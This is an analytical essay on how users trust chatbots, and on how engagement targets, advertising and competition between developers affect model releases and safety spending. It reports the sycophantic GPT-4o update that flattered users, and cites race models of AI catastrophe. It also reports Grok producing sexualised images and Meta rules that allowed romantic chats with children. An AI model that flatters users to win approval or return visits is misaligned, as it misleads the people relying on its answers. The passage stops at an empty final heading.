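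In a month-long study, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it, and spending less time with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Those who trusted it more also tended to be more dependent. But participants chose how long to talk, and those having a lonely month may have talked to it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made the average participant better or worse off. Dependence was low after the first week, averaging about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

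The random assignment gives firmer evidence about the effects of design. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, 42% longer than people who typed, but at the same amount of daily use they were less dependent than those who typed. The expressive voice apparently increased use without making each minute more harmful. The benefits of voice faded among the heaviest users.

### Whether warnings change behaviour

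The simplest remedy is a line telling users to check the answer. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning in a randomised trial on medical decisions and found that it failed. A medical trial can't settle how other users, such as landlords, behave, but *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on reliance and checking, reports a similar result. After an intervention taught people to be wary of AI as a source, their general trust fell, but false statements from the AI influenced their reasoning as much as before.

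That result makes sense, because a warning that appears under every answer doesn't help users find the wrong ones. The landlord would start checking if she thought the error rate was above 5%, since 5% of $200 is the $10 that a check costs. The warning gives no rate, and she already knows that the chatbot makes some mistakes. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that users may also stop noticing a repeated disclaimer, or take it as a sign of honesty and trust the chatbot more. Labels may have a similar weakness. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, people rated advice lower when told it came from an AI instead of a person, but it swayed them just as much.

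Some developers have removed warnings. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who also worked on the dependence study. He suggested that dropping disclaimers may be a way to win trust in the competition for users: "It's increasing the usage." This is hard to reconcile with the finding that warnings do nothing, unless warnings discourage people from asking a question without making them check the answer. In that case, a warning reduces the developer's business and does little to protect the remaining users. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) complain more broadly in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* that companies market AI as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for its failures.

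TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) advises businesses that use chatbots for serious matters to keep records, review answers, and have a way to pass difficult cases to a person.

Expressed uncertainty is more promising because it varies from answer to answer. Steyvers and colleagues worked out what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal probabilities, so that it wrote "I am not sure" only when its probability of being right was low. People's estimates became more accurate and they got better at spotting errors. Their own answers did not improve, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to find better ones. The landlord is in a stronger position because she could look up the rule whenever an answer expressed doubt.

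But having a model report its confidence helps users only if that confidence matches its accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A model that reported its confidence faithfully would therefore give too little warning on hard questions, where users most need it.

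Other designs try to make people think for themselves, an approach that *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes from giving them information about the system's reliability. A program might ask for the user's own answer before showing the AI's, or delay the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment from 2021, found that such designs reduced over-reliance on AI, but that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave them out.

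Displaying sources could help even if users still trust answers too much, because it makes checking cheaper. If a link to the relevant law cuts the landlord's cost of checking from $10 to $2, she will check even though she still thinks an unchecked answer costs her only $8. But this depends on her opening the link, and a row of sources can make an answer look as if somebody has already checked it.

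### People who trust too little

Some users do check what chatbots tell them. *Sword and Shield* (2025) examined how people use chatbots to create and counter disinformation. Many participants compared the chatbot's claims with other sources, and most relied on it only for low-stakes work such as brainstorming. The topic of disinformation may have made them more cautious, but their behavior shows that users can be careful when they have a reason to be.

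Users can also lose accuracy by distrusting a model. Participants in the Steyvers experiments agreed with the model on 82% of the multiple-choice questions. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Most participants were not experts, and they were poor at judging when the model was wrong.

Shaw and Nave's results support the same point more strongly. In their first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered accuracy by 14 when it was wrong. By those figures, people do better with a chatbot than without one if it is right more than about 36% of the time.

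In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot at most once. Without time pressure, they solved 52% of the puzzles. The regular users solved 80% when the chatbot was right and 20% when it was wrong. If it had been right 90% of the time and their behavior had stayed the same, they would have solved 74%. Participants chose how often to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But people who refuse to use a chatbot that is nearly always right probably give up a lot, and they probably include some of the Australians who told the University of Queensland that distrust keeps them from using AI.

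This evidence weakens any argument that users would be better off without AI. It is less useful as a defense of over-trust, because the regular users' 20% was far below what people managed alone. Regular users would have kept most of the gain and avoided much of the loss if they had known which answers to doubt.

### Why people check better models less

A more accurate chatbot can leave an over-trusting user worse off. Suppose the landlord's chatbot used to get 24% of her questions wrong, but she thought it got only 6% wrong. She expected an unchecked answer to cost her $12 on average, so she spent $10 checking each one and caught the errors. A new version gets 16% wrong, but she thinks it gets only 4% wrong. She now expects an unchecked answer to cost her $8, so she stops checking and loses $32 per question on average, instead of the $10 she used to spend.

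If she always guesses a quarter of the true error rate, she fails to check when she should if that rate is between 5% and 20%. Above 20% she checks, and below 5% she doesn't need to. He and colleagues proved a similar result for people who overestimate how closely an AI's choices match human preferences. A better AI can lead them to delegate decisions they should have kept. This can't happen to people who judge the AI correctly or whose habits don't change when it improves.

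Experience may not correct the belief, because users see a better model fail less often. If the landlord checks ten answers from a chatbot that is wrong 16% of the time, she has an 83% chance of finding at least one error. If it is wrong 2% of the time, her chance falls to 18%, so she will probably find no errors and conclude that checking wastes her time.

A user who doesn't check answers on small matters would be right not to. At an error rate of 2%, she would have to check 50 answers on average to catch one mistake, spending $500 worth of time to avoid a $200 loss. But the habit becomes dangerous when she carries it over to a decision that could cost her $10,000, because the same 50 checks would cost far less than the mistake.

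A tenant may need his landlord to check a chatbot's answers even when she doesn't need to for her own sake. Suppose each wrong answer costs her $200 and him another $1,500. Spending $500 to catch one would save them $1,700 between them, but only $200 of that would be hers, so she has no financial reason to check even if she knows the chatbot's exact error rate.

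## How growth targets shape what is released

A user who believes a wrong answer from ChatGPT may give it a thumbs-up. OpenAI has used such ratings to train new versions of ChatGPT, and also looks at them when deciding which version to release. Users' misplaced trust can therefore affect the next model as well as the decisions they make with the current one.

### From candidate to release

OpenAI described how it updates ChatGPT in unusual detail in May 2025, after an update went wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the process ran roughly as follows:

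1. Engineers train a pretrained model on examples of good answers. Then they have it write answers of its own, score them with several reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Different recipes produce different candidates.
2. Staff run offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions that involve no users. Some cover skills such as maths and coding, and others cover safety.
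3. Expert testers talk to the candidate and judge whether its behavior seems right. OpenAI calls this a "vibe check".
4. In an A/B test, a small group of users gets the candidate while others keep the current version. The company compares thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.
5. Managers weigh the results and decide whether to launch.
6. After the launch, staff monitor use and complaints, and can withdraw the update.

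At the time, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered what a malicious user might do. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track its progress. A candidate model that made up more facts than its predecessor could in principle have passed the safety tests.

Users' approval counts twice in this process, as a reward in training and as a result in the A/B test. Growth targets give it more weight because managers also judge whether a candidate model will bring people back. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. In the article, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalls that the company began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. Some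 researchers could not see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

### What a short trial can miss

An A/B test is good at detecting small changes in common behavior. Suppose a company gives a new model to 10,000 users and keeps another 10,000 on the old one. If 52% of the first group return the next day, compared with 50% of the second, that is 200 more people. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 70, so the company can be fairly confident that the new model brings people back.

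The same trial would probably miss a rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be seven people in a group of 10,000. If the candidate raised that rate by half, the trial would contain ten or eleven such people, and a difference of three or four often arises by chance. Among 800 million users, the same increase would mean 280,000 more people with these possible signs.

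The company would need about 110,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. OpenAI has far more users than that, so it could run a large enough trial, but it would also have to look for the harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that in spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

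Even a very large trial misses harms that appear after it ends. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his plan to put his savings into a café is brilliant. He gives the answer a thumbs-up and returns the next day for help choosing a name, but the café fails a year later. A week-long trial would record the good rating and the return visit but not the failure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, Turley was overseeing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

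HH combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

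An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose an honest answer earns 8 points from the main reward and 5 from users' ratings, while a flattering one earns 6 and 9. If the ratings have a weight of *w*, the totals are

honest: 8 + 5w
flattering: 6 + 9w.

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once the weight *w* is above 0.5. Suppose two separate changes to the recipe each add 0.3 to *w*. An engineer who tests either change alone finds that the honest answer still scores higher, 9.5 to 8.7. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, 11.4 to 11.

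OpenAI's published rules for the model's behavior discouraged sycophancy, but none of its launch tests measured it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its expert testers' sessions, but that some testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss the sycophancy.

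The two accounts agree about the decision itself. Managers had good test scores and favourable user data, and they launched the update despite the testers' unease. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day.

Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day, three days after completing the release, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

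OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer account of May 2 called the launch "the wrong call". The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. This was a substantial admission, and it means that until then good A/B results could outweigh a vague but correct warning from the people who knew the model best.

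The episode also gives some support to defenders of the market. OpenAI withdrew a product that had looked good in its own data, within days and without an order from any regulator, because users objected. But they objected to flattery that anybody could see, and the version OpenAI restored, a March release known as GG, was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, so hundreds of millions of people went back to using it.

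The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, and several families have sued. These cases give companies reason to look for such harm before a launch, though they cannot show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis that would not otherwise have happened. OpenAI says that question is still open.

### Code Orange

Some OpenAI staff had worried about training on users' ratings well before HH. People who worked on GPT-4o told The Wall Street Journal that earlier versions had learned from millions of daily comparisons in which users chose between two answers. Versions trained heavily on these choices were hardly better at science or reasoning in internal tests, but people liked them much more, and daily use rose by what one staff member called "a 'wow' bump". Some colleagues warned that relying too much on this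 feedback could make the model unsafe, according to the report, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

OpenAI did make ChatGPT safer during 2025. In August it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its safety researchers had proposed the reminders after a month-long study with MIT, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the proposal stalled for months. The colleagues' doubts had some basis, since participants had chosen how long to talk.

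The same month, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. A Stanford team tested GPT-5 with the charity Common Sense Media and found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October, OpenAI reported that further changes had reduced by 65% the share of replies that broke its mental health guidelines.

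Many users disliked the new model's colder tone, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

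The message treated the safer model's coldness as a problem for growth, which gives staff a reason to reconsider the changes that made it safer. The goal does not prove that anyone weakened a safeguard to reach it, since a company can also add users by making its product faster or more accurate. In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT act more like a friend again. Customers could now choose its personality.

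In December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the same kind of feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company now balances this feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Altman also wanted to top LM Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors choose between two models' answers. Fortune (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, a senior OpenAI executive, called the alert a standard way to focus a company. The code red also delayed OpenAI's advertising plans.

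ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and missed OpenAI's target of a billion by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Growth then recovered, and Business Today (2026) put it at 10% after the code red. By late October 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. That is about 50% more than a year earlier. These figures are weekly, so they don't show whether OpenAI met its 5% goal for daily users.

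Most of that growth came after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. According to To Vima, officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping the model partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but that understates its appeal, because only paying customers could use it and they had to pick it from a menu. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI took people's fondness for GPT-4o into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. So ChatGPT could grow without its most sycophantic model, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the growth came from accuracy, warmth or something else.

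### Grok and Meta's chatbots

OpenAI published its mistake. The evidence about two other developers comes mostly from leaks, and it varies in strength.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, obtained source code from Grok's website for The Washington Post. It contained instructions for companion characters. One told a character to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be extremely jealous. Another told a character to add a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. These documents are good evidence that xAI designed the characters to hold people's attention.

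In the same story, two people who worked at xAI said that Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. Two said that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Former staff also said that xAI relaxed its rules on training with sexual material, and that safety teams at X, Musk's social network, repeatedly warned managers that AI tools could produce illegal images. xAI and X did not answer the newspaper's detailed questions.

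In December 2025, xAI added Grok's image editor to X, where anyone with an account could use it. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors and that Grok refuses illegal requests. X later announced that it would stop users from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing where such images are illegal.

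Average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same part of December. The publicity could explain much of the increase, and the increase doesn't prove that xAI loosened its safeguards to raise downloads. It does show that a scandal doesn't always drive customers away. Many of the people in the pictures had never used Grok, so the harm to them was an externality, and Grok's users had little reason of their own to leave.

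Meta has confirmed the authenticity of its "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that set out what its chatbots could say on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. One passage allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", as Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* recounts from an August 2025 Reuters investigation. The rules did bar describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

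Meta said the passages were erroneous and contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. It admitted that its enforcement had been inconsistent. In a letter, Senator Edward Markey's office cited the timing as evidence that Meta has no regard for child safety. That is a politician's inference, but Meta's own account confirms that journalists' questions prompted the removal.

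The link between these rules and growth is less certain. Two people told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for releasing digital companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring, according to Common Dreams. Meta had no comment. If this account is right, his complaints might explain why staff wrote permissive rules, but the two people did not say that he had asked for this one.

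### What a longer conversation is worth

Whether a developer gains from another message depends on how the customer pays. If each reply costs the developer 0.2 cents, a user who sends 20 more messages than usual costs it an extra 4 cents.

| How the developer earns money | Extra revenue | Extra cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat monthly subscription | 0 | 4 cents | −4 cents |
| Business contract at 0.3 cents a reply | 6 cents | 4 cents | 2 cents |
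| One advertisement per ten replies, at 3 cents each | 6 cents | 4 cents | 2 cents |

The developer may accept the loss on a talkative subscriber if the habit of chatting keeps her from cancelling. A business that pays for each reply can see the bill and will object if the chatbot pads its conversations. With advertising, the user sees no bill, and the developer gains from extra messages only if the advertisements earn more than the computing costs. If each advertisement earned only 1 cent, the developer would lose 2 cents on the same 20 messages.

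Later messages can also be worth more to advertisers than earlier ones. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, OpenAI's system uses several turns of a conversation to infer what a person wants and runs an auction among advertisers. Someone who has only typed "holiday" is worth little to a hotel in Lisbon, but ten messages later she may be worth more because she has mentioned the city, the dates and her budget.

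OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on February 9, 2026. They appear to adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription that cost $8 a month at its US launch, but not on the more expensive plans. Advertising was bringing in $1bn a year when OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) appeared at the end of August. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, and OpenAI was extending it to 89 countries. After Cyber Monday, advertising revenue reached a rate of $3bn a year, or about $2.50 for each weekly user, compared with $240 a year from someone who pays $20 a month. The average for users who see advertisements must be higher, because the weekly total includes subscribers who don't.

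OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to advertisements. Free users can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages a day. During the test, OpenAI did not allow advertisements near discussions of health, mental health or politics, or in accounts it believed belonged to minors. These limits remove advertising revenue from some of the conversations where dependence could do the most harm, but they do less for a lonely person who talks until 3am about films, a topic they don't cover.

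OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and adds that advertisements do not influence answers. Reece (2026), a software developer, doubts that a company earning money from advertisements can easily avoid optimising for more of them. Fidji Simo, who wrote the promise, earlier led the launch of advertising in Facebook's news feed, according to Digiday, though her career is not evidence that OpenAI has broken it. The more important weakness is that the promise is narrow, since a company can ignore the length of each visit and still train its chatbot to make people visit more often.

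OpenAI also reported in March 2026 that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This suggests that the ads are not annoying users much, but it is weaker evidence that users are safe, because people often trust chatbots more than they should.

Meta can profit from a conversation with Meta AI without putting an advertisement in it. The company said in October 2025 that it would use these conversations to choose the posts and advertisements people see on its other apps. If a user asks the assistant about hiking, Meta can show her advertisements for boots on Instagram, and more details about her trip help it choose which boots to show.

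OpenAI released the GPT-4o update more than nine months before its first advertisement, so advertising cannot explain that update. Subscriptions, investors' expectations and a dashboard of daily users had already given the company enough reason to want more conversation, and advertising adds another.

### Whether return visits measure usefulness

OpenAI has responded to the criticism by saying that people come back to things that help them. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) distinguishes return visits from time spent, and argues that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Someone who wants her lab results explained would rather it took two minutes than 20. If she comes back next month with another question, she probably found the first answer useful.

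Not every engagement target should be treated as a sign of bad faith. Return visits are a better measure than xAI's active seconds, by which a slow, padded answer would be a success. A developer that ignored return visits would also have trouble noticing when its product had become worse. A warm manner can also be valuable in itself. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents.

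People returned to HH more often, but OpenAI concluded within days that it should not have released it. In experiments, people were also more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side in a quarrel. If a more accurate model and a more flattering one both raise the daily return rate from 50% to 52%, a manager cannot tell from that figure which one she has built.

A developer could separate the two by checking later whether the advice turned out well. It could keep a random group of users on the old model for six months, then ask them and users of the new model what they did with the answers and whether they regret it. OpenAI has said that it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness. But a six-month trial can't be completed within the period of a target that runs from October to the end of December.

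Return visits measure the quality of answers best when users find out quickly whether an answer was right. A programmer runs the code and sees it fail. But a landlord who was given the wrong notice period may use the chatbot every day for a month before the tenant's lawyer writes to her, and until then each visit counts as evidence that the answer was good.

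## How competition between developers affects testing and safety spending

A developer that waited six months to see how its model's advice turned out would learn more about whether the advice was good, but its rivals could release better models in the meantime. The revenue it would lose by waiting depends on how fast they release, which depends partly on what they expect the developer to do. Economists study such problems by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no firm would gain by changing only its own.

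### A race with one winner

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The value of *e* ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

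If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, with e = 1, μ = 1 and a safety level of 0.8 each, either team can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 51% by cutting its safety to 0.79. Since a win avoids disaster about 80% of the time, the extra point adds about 0.8 points to the team's chance of winning safely. The cut also makes disaster one point more likely in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.5 points. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the two are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team expects half of what it would get if both took full precautions.

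With *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level is s = μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety). Five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.2, which gives an 80% chance of disaster. Two teams that consider losing only half as bad as a disaster would take full precautions.

This race is more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities, because the leader can then be only as careful as its lead allows, and leads are often small. The average risk for the two teams rises from 50% to 67%. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, examine a pledge by all firms to donate part of their profits if they win. If the firms pledged half and valued the donations as highly as their own profits, the 67% risk would fall to 42%. The risk would stay at 67% if they placed no value on the donations.

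Chatbot makers are not in quite this position, because a customer who buys the first good model can switch to a better one a few months later. Safety can also help a product sell. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe. In such markets, a firm gives up little or no performance by being careful.

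When safety and performance conflict, a company may have to spend a larger share of its budget on safety as it grows. In one version of the model by Jensen and colleagues, safety and performance each rise with the square root of the computing power spent on them, and doubling performance makes a system four times as hard to keep safe. If a developer doubles its computing for both, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29%. To keep the odds unchanged, it would have to quadruple its computing for safety instead of doubling it.

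### When firms hold back without being forced

Companies adjust their precautions in response to their rivals. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change their development speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily in the background, and whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

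| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| g | Speed of safety research, as a share of the fastest possible AI development | 0.5 |
| α | Yearly growth in a firm's profit from its own development at full speed | 10% |
| β | Yearly fall in its profit from its rival's development at full speed | 6% |
| λ | Yearly chance of disaster while capability is ahead of safety | Varies |

Here *g* has nothing to do with the lost revenue in the spending formula. The example figures are invented.

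If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by α − β, or 4% a year. If both keep pace with safety research, profit grows half as fast, at 2%, and there is no risk. Restraint therefore costs each firm 2% of growth a year, while racing costs it a yearly chance λ of losing everything. Both are better off with restraint when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.04 = 2% a year.

The danger may grow as capability gets further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh state the condition in terms of an "effective hazard", the constant yearly risk that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the changing risk does.

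When the hazard is above 2% a year, the two firms can sustain restraint, but they may still race. The danger depends on whichever firm is ahead, so a firm that is level with a racing rival doesn't reduce the risk by stopping. A leader that slows down provides safety only for the short time until the rival catches up. If it slows to the speed of safety research, it gives up half of its own 10% growth and still loses 6% to the rival's progress. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, or 5% a year. Between 2% and 5%, each firm will race if it expects its rival to race and hold back if it expects restraint.

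Above 5%, constant racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. But firms that are already far ahead of safety research may keep racing, because waiting for it to catch up would take years, and they would be in danger throughout.

The result gives some support to the view that shared danger will make companies careful, but only for disasters that end the companies' own profits. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident is 3%, but two in three accidents harm only outsiders and the companies go on selling. The companies then face only a 1% yearly chance of losing their profits, and at that level of risk they race. The model leaves out harms such as the tenant's hotel bill, so it gives no reason to expect companies to be careful about ordinary wrong answers.

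Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. With the figures in the table and a constant hazard of 3%, restraint survives if each firm can see the other's progress within about 4.8 years. At a hazard of 2.1%, the limit is about five months. In the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, information raised the risk, because teams set their safety levels only once and could not respond to what a rival did later. Learning that a rival was close therefore gave a team a reason to cut corners. When firms can respond to each other over time, seeing that a rival has kept its word gives a firm a reason to continue its own restraint.

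The model can't be used to predict how much the firms would spend on safety, because safety research in it advances at the same speed whatever they do. But faster safety research would lower both thresholds. With g = 0.8, restraint becomes possible at a hazard of 0.8% a year, and constant racing stops being an equilibrium above 2%.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much rivalry speeds up AI development. Three labs pass through a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months if they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint profits.

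The labs move faster when racing than under the common rule for two reasons. They compete for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives early, and each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two bear the rest. Without the contest, the labs would take 55 months, so the contest explains 37 of the 51 months' difference between racing and following the common rule. If each lab first had to count all the danger it added, removing the contest afterwards would account for about 32 of the 51 months. Either way, the contest explains roughly two-thirds of the difference.

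Gan mainly reports the effect on the probability of catastrophe, where the order matters much more:

| Contest's share of the extra risk | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Remove it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

Competition for a lead and a developer's disregard for some of the danger it creates multiply each other's effect on risk. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same lead over competitors.

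These figures describe a scenario whose assumptions partly produce the contest's large share. Gan assumes that racing labs devote half of their computing to research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, reproduces the assumed race. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%, although those estimates aren't conditional on such a fast takeoff.

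In this model, when every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing, the labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. That would leave no computing for customers. A real company has to serve customers to pay for its computers, so the model probably exaggerates how far labs would offset extra safety work by speeding up research.

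### An experiment with people

Theory assumes that firms calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do when they play a race for money. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs, and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more points straight away:

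| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

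The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general taste for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

One possible reason is that a single unsafe round raises a player's expected score at every level of risk, as long as the rival does not respond. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, she finishes half a step ahead and gets 110.4 points if she avoids a setback. Even at the maximum risk level of 90%, her chance of a setback is only 10%, so her expected score is about 99.

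In a later analysis of 338 players, people responded to their rivals' moves. When a player was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 84% higher if the rival had just played Unsafe than if the rival had played Safe. When both had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for a player one step behind than for one who was level.

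The effect of falling behind is the weaker of these findings, even though it appears in the paper's title. It was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The researchers also had not planned these comparisons in advance, which makes a chance result more likely.

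Fear may not explain the Unsafe choices either. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Are More Diverse* that the loser of the race never faces the setback, so a player who expects to lose can play Unsafe and collect the extra points without risking it. They also ran the game with seven AI models, which followed no common strategy. The models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race, so their choices are a poor guide to what managers would do.

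A game like this can show that people who are not especially fond of risk can take more of it when a rival does, but not how strong the effect is in a company with lawyers, business customers and a board. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment also doesn't show that people take more risks with competition than without it. Players bore the losses from their own risks, whereas a developer can shift some of its losses onto other people, so the experiment may understate a developer's temptation to take risks.

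### How long developers test their models

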